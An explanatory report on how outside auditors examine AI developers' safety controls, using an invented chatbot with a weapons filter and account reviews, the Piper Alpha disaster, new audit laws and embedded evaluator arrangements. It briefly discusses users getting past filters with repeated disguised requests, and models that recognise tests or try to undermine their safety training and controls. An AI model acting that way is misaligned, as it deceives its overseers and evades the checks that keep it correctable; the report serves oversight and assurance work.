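# Auditing AI safety controls: claims, evidence and assurance

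## What an audit of an AI safety control has to establish

Companies that build advanced AI systems take measures to keep those systems from causing harm. They filter what people ask and what the models answer, investigate suspicious accounts, test new models in isolated environments, and limit who can reach a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model. In an audit of such a measure, someone outside the company examines whether the company's statements about it are true. This is a much smaller task than deciding whether an AI system is safe, though it takes a good deal more work than reading the company's policy.

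Outsiders need auditors because they mostly cannot inspect an AI developer's safety controls themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, policymakers, investors and insurers all need to know whether promised safeguards exist, but many of the relevant details are confidential and take an expert to interpret. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how a filter works would also help people get around it. A few people therefore have to inspect the controls on behalf of everyone else, who must then judge how much to rely on the inspection.

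Suppose a developer keeps a list of the staff who may access a model's weights, and its systems block everyone else. The list and the blocking together are a *control*, a technical measure or human procedure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm. "Only listed staff accessed the weights this year" is a *claim*, a statement about the control that can be true or false. The auditor judges the claim against *criteria*, such as a law, a technical standard or the developer's own security policy. *Evidence* is anything that bears on whether the claim is true, such as access logs or the auditor's own attempt to access the weights without permission.

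The *argument* is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, and it is easy to leave out. An access log that shows no unauthorised users supports the claim only if the log covers every route to the weights and nobody could have edited it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing AI by its behaviour, calls a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the conclusion. A claim based on an access log can be fragile in this sense, although the paper is mostly about much harder claims, such as that a model has no hidden objectives, and accepts that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower properties.

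*Assurance* is the degree of justified confidence in a claim after somebody has examined the evidence and argument for it. An *assurance case* sets out the claim, argument and evidence in one structure so that a reader can find the weak step. When the claim is that a system is acceptably safe, engineers call the assurance case a *safety case*.

An audit involves the developer, who makes the claim; the auditor, who examines it; and the users of the report, who rely on the result. These users may or may not also use the AI product. The division comes from accounting. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, calls them the responsible party, the practitioner and the users, and notes that either the responsible party or the users may hire the practitioner. It also advises practitioners to turn down work if they cannot identify a typical user. Without some idea of who will read the report,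 the practitioner may be unable to judge whether the criteria are suitable. Reports on public websites pose a difficulty because they will reach people who don't know their purpose.

### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea operated by Occidental Petroleum, exploded and burned on July 6, 1988, killing 167 people. One of its controls was a permit-to-work system. Before a crew worked on any equipment, a central point on the platform issued a written permit, so that one crew would not switch on what another had taken apart.

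The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which condenses Lord Cullen's public inquiry, gives the most likely sequence of events. A spare pump had two open permits, one for repairing it and one for testing its relief valve. A crew had removed the valve and loosely fitted a blank in its place. They had not finished when the shift ended, so the supervisor suspended the valve permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operations staff. The two permits did not refer to each other, and nobody mentioned the valve at the handover. When the pump in use failed later that evening, the control room staff knew only about the repair permit and had the spare started. Gas leaked from the blank and caught fire.

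Occidental had a written permit procedure, so an auditor who asked whether one existed would have received a truthful yes. That answer would not have shown whether staff followed the procedure on an ordinary shift. Permits were often missing signatures and gas test results, and operations staff often closed them without inspecting the work. In a 2013 speech quoted in Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury*, Lord Cullen described the system as inadequate in itself and also "habitually and frequently departed from".

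Occidental's managers concluded that the permit system was working because the lead safety operator, who monitored the permits, reported no problems. Vielvoye (1990), who covered the inquiry's report for the *Oil & Gas Journal*, lists this reliance on the absence of feedback among Lord Cullen's criticisms of the company. The managers would have heard of no problems whether the permits worked or nobody was checking them, so the lack of reports did not justify their confidence. Better evidence was available. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, a senior maintenance technician had raised concerns about the permits at corporate headquarters earlier that year, and the company had already pleaded guilty in a case over a worker's death that a permit problem had helped to cause.

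Outside inspectors did no better. The Department of Energy inspected the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, the month before the explosion. Lord Cullen found these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use", as Vielvoye quotes him. They missed deficiencies that were easy to find, so the fact that an inspector had visited was little evidence that the platform was safe.

A true claim can also lack assurance. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, writes from experience of offshore regulation that some poor installations submitted flattering safety cases, and that some well-managed ones submitted poor cases that did not do them justice. The well-managed installations were safe, but their operators had not given outsiders good reason to believe so. A fair audit report therefore distinguishes claims the auditor could not confirm from claims the auditor found to be false.

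### Two traditions

Auditors of AI controls can borrow from two older professions, which start from opposite ends.

In a financial audit, a company's managers assert in its accounts that it made certain sales and owns certain assets. Someone else, the auditor, checks these assertions against the company's records and the actual sales and assets, then issues an opinion. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) summarises the accounting sense of "audit" as a review of a business's statements and records to verify that they match the activities they represent. Accountants have since extended the method well beyond accounts. The international standard for this broader work, ISAE 3000, applies to almost any subject for which there are, in ICAEW's list, three parties, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence and a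 written report. APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), taken from the Australian version, defines the purpose of the auditor's conclusion as "to enhance the degree of confidence of the intended users", meaning the report's readers.

The strength of this tradition is that it separates the person who makes the statement from the person who checks it. But the auditor checks only the claim as stated, which may be a poor one to check, and readers tend to assume the audit covers more. Brundage and colleagues use the accountants' term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees (no fraud, for example) and the more limited job the auditor took on.

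Safety engineers begin with the danger and require whoever creates it to explain, in a safety case, why the precautions are good enough. This requirement mostly arrived after disasters. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) traces its history across British industry. The nuclear industry came first, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, when the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959 (revised in 1965) introduced licences and with them safety cases. The railways followed in 1994, after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash and during a privatisation that split the network among many companies. In defence, the requirement came through procurement, when the Ministry of Defence wrote safety cases into its standard for buying equipment in 1996.

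The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) recounts that the first of Lord Cullen's 106 recommendations was to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Onshore chemical plants had been filing safety reports since the 1980s, and Barrell (1992), as head of the division that would enforce the offshore rules, explained the difference in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. The onshore reports only had to give certain information, whereas an offshore safety case had to demonstrate that the arrangements were adequate, and the regulator had to accept or refuse it. Barrell thought it would make no sense to require a demonstration without saying whether it had succeeded.

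A law can list the precautions a company must take, or it can set a goal and require the company to argue that its precautions meet it. Wilkinson illustrates the choice with two old British factory rules. One forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. An inspector can check compliance with that rule against a record. The other required that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", which leaves the factory to explain why its fence counts as secure. AI developers usually have to make this second kind of case, because they design most of their own controls and there is little settled practice to measure them against.

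The explanation has much the same structure everywhere. *Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation published for its inspectors in June 2026, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety". Inspectors expect a clear trail from the claims (assertions) through the arguments (reasoning) to the evidence.

An audit of an AI control needs both accounting, to find out whether a claim is true, and engineering, to find out whether anyone is safer if it is. The offshore regulations combined the two. Barrell describes a duty on operators to have their safety management audited by people independent of line management, who were to examine performance against the standards and then the standards themselves.

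### What writers mean by "audit" and "assurance"

Other publications use "audit" and "assurance" in several incompatible senses. *Guidelines on Conducting Assurance Engagements*, from Uganda's institute of accountants (ICPAU), notes that people commonly use "assurance" for any work that gives the recipient confidence.

Kim and colleagues distinguish sharply between audit and assurance. They define an audit as a review of outcomes, mostly after a system is in use, that tends to be punitive. Assurance also covers the process, continues throughout the system's life and aims to be constructive, with audit as one part of it. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for the whole. Brundage and colleagues use the word this way. Their audits cover a company's practices and records as well as its technology, and assurance is what the audit provides.

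Other papers depart further from the usual meanings of these words. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), the auditors are part of the developer, and they check, among other things, whether classifiers reliably block harmful outputs when people try to defeat them. The most misleading usage is in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the safety plans of twelve developers and uses "assurance processes" to mean measures against losing control of an AI system. The best developer scored 30 percent on these measures. A reader who knows "assurance" from accounting could easily take that as a grade for outside checking, but it is a grade for plans to build a type of control.

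From here on, "audit" means an examination of a developer's claim by someone outside the developer, and "internal audit" means one by the company's own checkers. "Assurance" means the justified confidence that results. It never means the work of checking or a control, except in the names of standards and the phrase "assurance case". This is close to how Brundage and colleagues use the words.

### A developer, a filter and 12,000 accounts

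An invented example illustrates each step of the audit. A developer offers a chatbot to the public and makes two claims about it. The first is that a classifier, a smaller model that sorts each request, blocks requests for help with weapons. The second is that a person reviews every flagged account within 24 hours. The audit covers six months, during which the system flagged 12,000 accounts, about 66 a day.

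The developer first gives the auditor its policy, which describes both measures in detail. The policy proves only that somebody wrote a procedure, and a visitor to Piper Alpha could have obtained the same kind of proof.

The two controls fail in different ways. The review is a human procedure, and it fails when a reviewer is late, skips an account or barely looks at it. Each review should leave a record. *AI Governance Control Stack for Operational Stability* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which records each control must produce, such as logs and configuration files, so that nobody has to rely on a declaration of compliance. If the developer did that, the auditor can expect to inspect up to 12,000 entries, each showing when the account was flagged and when it was reviewed.

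When the classifier misses a dangerous request, it flags no account, so the figure of 12,000 flagged accounts is almost no evidence of whether the first statement is true. A good classifier that received many dangerous requests could flag that many accounts, but so could a bad one that flagged chemistry homework and let the dangerous requests through. To find out which it is, the auditor needs evidence from outside the list of flagged accounts, for instance from sending the classifier test requests.

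Suppose the entries show that a person opened all 12,000 accounts within 24 hours but closed each one after ten seconds. The second statement is true, but it is hard to see how the control protects anyone. Now suppose the reviewers were careful and punctual for all six months, but the developer deleted the review records at the end of every month. The second statement is still true and the control may be excellent, but the auditor can confirm very little of this.

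## Agreeing the terms of the audit: criteria, access and independence

Before testing the chatbot's filter and account reviews, the auditor has to agree with the developer on what counts as passing, what the auditor may examine, who pays, and who controls the report. The developer has an interest in all of these terms, and careful testing later cannot make up for bad ones. For example, an auditor who may only read the policy can give an opinion on the policy, but not on whether the filter and reviews work.

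### Compliance or adequacy

Large AI developers usually publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document that sets out which dangers they watch for and how they will respond. In a *compliance review*, the auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework. In an *adequacy review*, the auditor judges whether following the framework would keep people safe enough.

The chatbot developer could easily pass a compliance review and fail an adequacy review. Suppose the developer commits in its framework only to the 24-hour review. Reviewers who close each account after ten seconds, about 33 hours' work over six months, would keep that commitment and pass a compliance review, because the framework doesn't require them to read the conversations. Even careful reviewers who meet the deadline might act too late, since a person can get weapons instructions from a chatbot in a few minutes and has the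 rest of the 24 hours to use them.

Real frameworks have the same gap. A developer could fully follow even the best of the twelve safety plans scored in 2025 and still lack most of the measures it needs to avoid losing control of an AI system.

Compliance reviews do have advantages, though. The framework is already in writing, the records either exist or don't, and two competent auditors should reach the same answer. These reviews also hold a company to its word. But if an auditor is going to check every promise, the company's lawyers have a good reason to make fewer of them in future, and a developer can make its next audit much easier by changing "within 24 hours" to "promptly".

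An adequacy review addresses the question most outsiders care about, but it requires the auditor to judge how much risk is acceptable. Experts can disagree about that in good faith, and a developer that dislikes the result can dismiss it as one firm's opinion. The British offshore regulator could refuse an inadequate safety case, whereas an AI auditor can usually only write a report.

A sensible compromise is to check all controls for compliance and check adequacy only for the few whose failure would do the most harm. The audit report must then state which kind of review produced each conclusion, because readers tend to take "the developer follows its framework" to mean that the framework is good.

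### What current rules ask of the auditor

Illinois has the first American law that requires outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026, after the House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audit requirement applies to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and develop models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

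According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, the auditor's main task is to judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act. The auditor must also describe and explain any material deviations, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have real power to do the job.

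This is mostly a compliance review. The Act obliges a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to check whether the developer kept its commitments, as well as checking the paperwork. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the framework must cover the thresholds that the developer uses to spot a dangerous model and the precautions it then applies. Because the developer writes the framework, it could choose high thresholds and weak precautions and still comply. The auditor also has to interpret the words "substantially" and "material", for example by deciding whether a filter being off for three days in a year is a material deviation.

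The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and insist that the auditor read sensitive material on its premises. Levi and colleagues add that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Those standards normally require auditors to keep working papers so that someone else can see how they reached their conclusions, which will be difficult for an auditor who may not take notes.

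Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. According to Latham & Watkins, the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General also receive a redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the law may never see the passages that matter most. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

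California has a new law regulating AI auditors, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The state will open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date anyone who sells or carries out an audit covered by the law must be registered. Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the registry.

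Its companion, SB 813, lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) explains that the state has until January 1, 2028 to act on how it will select and regulate them, and must convene working groups to help identify standards. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the law's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as voluntary. Illinois will therefore require audits a year before California has a register of auditors, and California's own frontier AI law does not require an audit.

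In late September 2026, President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed to some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

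This means the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors might judge them against. A careful auditor would want to see those standards before taking the job. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out another gap in the accord. It does not define who is qualified to do these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. The point seems right, even though Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do the work.

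The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories are expected to bring in independent evaluators for the models that pose the greatest risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. The code does not require an annual audit of the company, which is separate from outside evaluation of a model. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models.

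### What the auditor is allowed to see

Access comes in rough levels, and each leaves something unchecked. In the chatbot example they would work out as follows.

| Level of access | What the auditor can check | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the chatbot answers test requests for help with weapons | Whether the filter or the chatbot itself refused; everything about the account reviews |
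| Documents | What the developer tells its reviewers to do | Whether they do it |
| Partial internals | How the filter scores each test request; review records that the developer exports | Records the developer left out; products that bypass the filter |
| Full internals | The review system itself, the filter's live settings, what reviewers say about their work | Anything nobody recorded or is willing to mention |

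An auditor does not always need the deepest level of access. They can check the 24-hour claim by reading the review records where the system stores them and confirming that nobody could have removed any. To check the filter, they need to send it requests directly, and would learn little more from reading the company's email. Deeper access also increases the risk of leaks, because each extra person who can reach a model's weights or learn a filter's blind spots could leak them. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels in which stronger conclusions need deeper access.

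METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has worked at several of these levels. When it reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, it relied largely on documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence including a version of the report with five passages that the public version left out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR therefore saw much more than the public did, but most of it was material that Anthropic's staff had written about their own company.

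METR (2026) had partial access to the internals of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering) and updated answers to a questionnaire. With this access, an evaluator can tell whether a model is unable to do something dangerous or just declines to. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post before publication, which METR noted at the top of the post.

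Outsiders learn very little about a company by testing its finished model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst dangers could arise while the company is using a model internally, long before release. Others depend on procedures, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Models can also notice that they are being tested. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees, and it was preparing to become such an evaluator at the time. The point about procedures matters most for audits of controls, and it holds regardless of Apollo's interest in the conclusion, because no number of test requests would reveal that a developer had forgotten to monitor one of its own systems.

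### Assessors inside the company

In autumn 2026 two developers began letting outsiders work inside their offices. They offered quite different terms.

On October 15, Anthropic became the first company to announce employee-like access for independent evaluators, a team from METR. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compares the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside a bank. Six METR staff got company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

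METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

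Readers of that assessment get the conclusion but have to take much of the argument on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and outsiders can't check. Readers do know what is missing, because METR had the right to mention redactions. Without that right, the same text would have looked complete.

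On November 16, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would each carry out an assessment within an agreed scope (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety training or controls. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has six weeks on site to examine OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. OpenAI's protocols also provide for dispute resolution, conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

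These terms seem better than having OpenAI's lawyers approve the whole text, as METR had to accept in June, but they are weaker than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that OpenAI had invited credible assessors at all, since nobody had forced it to, but agreed that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge.

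Six weeks on one set of tests may well produce a more useful finding than six months of unfocused work. But readers may overlook the narrow scope and take a report on OpenAI's deception tests as a report on OpenAI as a whole. To guard against this, Apollo negotiated the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly.

The developer's right to delay publication needs similar care. If an auditor finds a way around a weapons filter, the developer should have time to fix it before the auditor publishes the details. But an open-ended delay could hold the report back until after the next model is released, when the audited model may no longer be in use. An auditor would do well to agree a maximum delay in advance, and to keep the right to state publicly that a delay is in effect.

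### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All these assessors work on the developer's premises at its invitation, and the developer funds some of them. Anthropic says that independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in AI's reputation as well as in the contract. Anthropic concedes part of the problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture but believes pooled or government funding would be better.

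Economists have tested what happens when the company under audit stops choosing and paying its auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to randomly assign about half of 473 plants to a different audit scheme for two years.

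The new scheme assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians then revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59 percent. Suspiciously many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new scheme were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a plant. Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest auditors. Plants under the new scheme also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard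 deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can ruin an audit. But the experiment changed several incentives at once, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from random assignment, how much from central payment, and how much from auditors knowing that a technician might repeat the reading.

An AI audit would also be harder to recheck than a chimney inspection. A second auditor can easily compare the times in the chatbot developer's review log, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether the reviewers exercised good judgement.

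The Illinois law deals with only some of this. It forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the hope of being hired again next year gives the auditor much the same incentive as a bonus for a favourable report. Illinois will charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of running the law, so a similar levy could pay for state-assigned auditors.

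Random assignment needs a good supply of auditors, though, and Latham & Watkins expect few at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may have no audit experience or may be too close to the developers. With three qualified firms in the market, one of which helped to design the filter, only two are left to choose from at random. Repeat checks on a sample of each auditor's work would be easier at first.

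### Internal audit

A developer can also employ its own auditors, who check the company's other departments and report directly to the board, not to the managers whose work they examine. The accord's internal teams might or might not qualify. A team that runs the safety monitoring and then reports that the monitoring is fine is assessing its own work.

Internal auditors can see far more, and sooner, than most outsiders. They could check the chatbot's review log every week and notice in the second month that reviews had shrunk to ten seconds, whereas an outside auditor might arrive after all 12,000 were finished. The company also has less reason to hide trade secrets from its own staff. But internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries and promotions, and the board can ignore a damning report. At Piper Alpha, Occidental employed someone to monitor the permits, and managers were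 reassured because he reported no problems. When an internal auditor reports few problems, the board can be reassured only if it knows what the auditor examined.

For the public, internal audit is therefore a poor substitute for an outside audit, though it can make one cheaper and better. ISA 610, the financial auditing standard on using internal auditors' work, requires outside auditors to consider how objective, competent and systematic the internal auditors are, and then to repeat some of their checks. The chatbot's auditor could do this for the account reviews by re-examining some of the entries the internal auditors had checked. For the filter, the auditor would do better to write new test requests. If the internal auditors had borrowed theirs from the team that built the filter, repeating them would only confirm that the filter blocks requests its builders had already thought of.

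## Turning a company's statement into a claim that can be tested

An auditor cannot test either of the chatbot developer's two statements as written. "A person reviews every flagged account within 24 hours" might be true if the clock starts when a reviewer takes the account from a queue, but false if it starts when the system raises the flag. The auditor and the developer should agree on when the clock starts before anyone opens the records, because afterwards each will know which reading gives the answer they would prefer.

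### The parts of a testable claim

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international standard on assurance vocabulary, defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the value of an "unambiguously defined property" for a certain time and under stated conditions. When a control is audited, it helps to write down six parts of the claim.

| Part | Account reviews | Weapons filter |
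|---|---|---|
| Subject: what the claim is about | The review team for the public chatbot | The classifier running on the public chatbot |
| Property: what has to be true of it | A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation and records a decision | The user gets no answer to the request |
| Population: which cases count | Every account the classifier flagged (12,000) | Requests for instructions for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
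| Threshold: how much is enough | All of them, within 24 hours of the flag | At least 99 percent |
| Period | January 1 to June 30, 2026 | January 1 to June 30, 2026 |
| Conditions | Weekends, holidays and outages included | Every language the chatbot supports; disguised requests included |

The first statement was "A person reviews every flagged account within 24 hours." The testable claim is "From January 1 to June 30, 2026, for every account the classifier flagged on the public chatbot, a trained reviewer read the flagged conversation and recorded a decision within 24 hours of the flag, including on weekends, on holidays and during outages."

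The other statement, "A classifier blocks requests for help with weapons," becomes "From January 1 to June 30, 2026, the classifier on the public chatbot blocked at least 99 percent of requests, including disguised ones, for instructions for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in every language the chatbot supports."

The property usually takes the most work. Here, the new wording rules out the ten-second reviews, which the old wording arguably allowed.

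The population is easy to get wrong because the developer usually supplies the list. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing companies' controls over financial reporting, treats existence and completeness as separate assertions. Here, existence means that every review in the log took place, and completeness means that every flagged account is in the log. An auditor who starts from the review log can check only existence. To check completeness, the auditor has to start from the classifier's record of flags and look for the matching reviews. The auditor also needs the log for July 1, since an account flagged late on June 30 could still be reviewed on time the next day.

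If the statement says "every," one late review out of 12,000 makes it false. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without operating perfectly every time, so the auditor could report both that the statement was false and that the control worked. If the developer would rather promise 99 percent, it should change its public statement and set a maximum wait for the other 1 percent. Otherwise, 120 accounts could wait weeks for review.

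The filter's 99 percent figure is a rate per request, but the danger depends on whether a person eventually gets through, and one person can make many requests. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 wordings has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, of succeeding at least once. The true chance could well be higher, because people learn from their failed attempts. A filter that blocked every message would also satisfy the claim, so the claim needs a limit on how many harmless requests the filter may block.

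The new filter claim is narrower than the old one because it leaves out guns and explosives, which an ordinary reader would have expected "weapons" to include. Narrowing a claim to fit the evidence is legitimate, but a developer could keep narrowing it until it was trivial. The audit report should therefore print the old and new wording together. The developer also has to agree that the new wording is what it meant, or the auditor will be testing a claim the developer didn't make.

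Samadi (2026) gives a rather different list in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, which covers public documents such as safety reports. Samadi also wants readers to be able to identify the threat, the evidence and the decision that depends on the claim. Adding the decision is useful, because the 99 percent threshold would have little effect if the filter's success rate could fall to 97 percent without anyone at the developer having to act.

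### From a written policy to an acceptable risk

Developers can make claims of very different strength about the same control. The table lists six claims about the account reviews, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence still missing for the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | The written 24-hour procedure | An analysis of whether the procedure would stop a dangerous user in time |
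| The control is well designed | That analysis | The working review queue, and staff to run it |
| The control is in place | The queue, connected to the classifier, and a staff rota | Records from ordinary days throughout the period |
| The control operates | Complete, timely records for the 12,000 accounts | Proof that reviewers made the right decisions and stopped dangerous users |
| The control achieves its aim | Experts' re-examination of decisions, and trials with planted accounts | An estimate of the harm that still gets through, and a limit to compare it with |
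| The remaining risk is acceptable | That estimate and limit, and a reason to accept the limit | |

Established standards make some of the same distinctions. In the assessment step of the *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* from NIST, the American government's standards institute, assessors check whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". Accountants distinguish *design effectiveness* from *operating effectiveness*. A control has design effectiveness if it would achieve its aim when carried out as described by competent people with the necessary authority. It has operating effectiveness if such people did carry it out as described. The ten-second reviews could meet the second test even if their design was too weak to achieve their aim.

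Developers have not always followed their own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that xAI committed in its safety framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish them. Anyone who had checked only the framework would have credited xAI with sharing the results.

Evidence for a stronger claim sometimes supports a weaker one. If the auditor sends the filter well-chosen requests today and it blocks nearly all of them, the filter is in place today, regardless of what is in the policy. But the test does not show that it was running in February.

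These claims are also easier to disprove than to prove. PCAOB notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not operating effectively than to conclude that it is. One flagged account that nobody opened is enough to disprove a claim that every flagged account was reviewed, whereas proving it requires evidence for all 12,000.

The last claim depends on a limit that somebody has to choose, and the auditor has to know who chose it and why. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests were above them. An auditor using the draft could have found that the model exceeded these thresholds, but the final version dropped them.

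### Claims about absence, the future and "industry standard"

"No unauthorised person accessed the weights" and "the model cannot help anyone build a weapon" are both claims that something is absent, but an auditor has to test them differently. The auditor can check the first against the developer's record of access to the weights, if that record is complete. The second can't be checked exhaustively because nobody can list every request a person might make of a model, and tests that find no harmful help don't prove that the model can't give it. The auditor therefore has to turn the second statement into a claim about a particular search.

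*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented example to show how much a claim can change when it is made testable. The original claim is that a training method keeps a model's "uplift" (the extra help it gives someone who is making a weapon) below a critical threshold. The narrower claim is that the model did not exceed a medium level of uplift on 2,400 test prompts. The testers used a named version of the model with its safeguards off and without software that would let it act as an agent. They had not estimated how often the judges of its answers made mistakes, or checked whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test. With these details, readers can see that the result is little evidence of what the model could do as an agent. Another claim in this otherwise careful example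 mistakenly uses "reduces" for a rise in the refusal rate from 71 to 94 percent with training.

If no independent expert may inspect the evidence for a claim, Vishwarupe and colleagues would let researchers use the claim only as background, not to justify releasing a model. This seems a sensible rule for audits too, although it would hurt honest developers who keep their most dangerous tests secret.

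Auditors can only inspect records that already exist, so a claim about the future has to become a claim about the present that states when it expires. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that auditors state the assumptions it depends on. For the filter, the auditor might write that the result holds until the developer changes the classifier, its settings or the model behind the chatbot.

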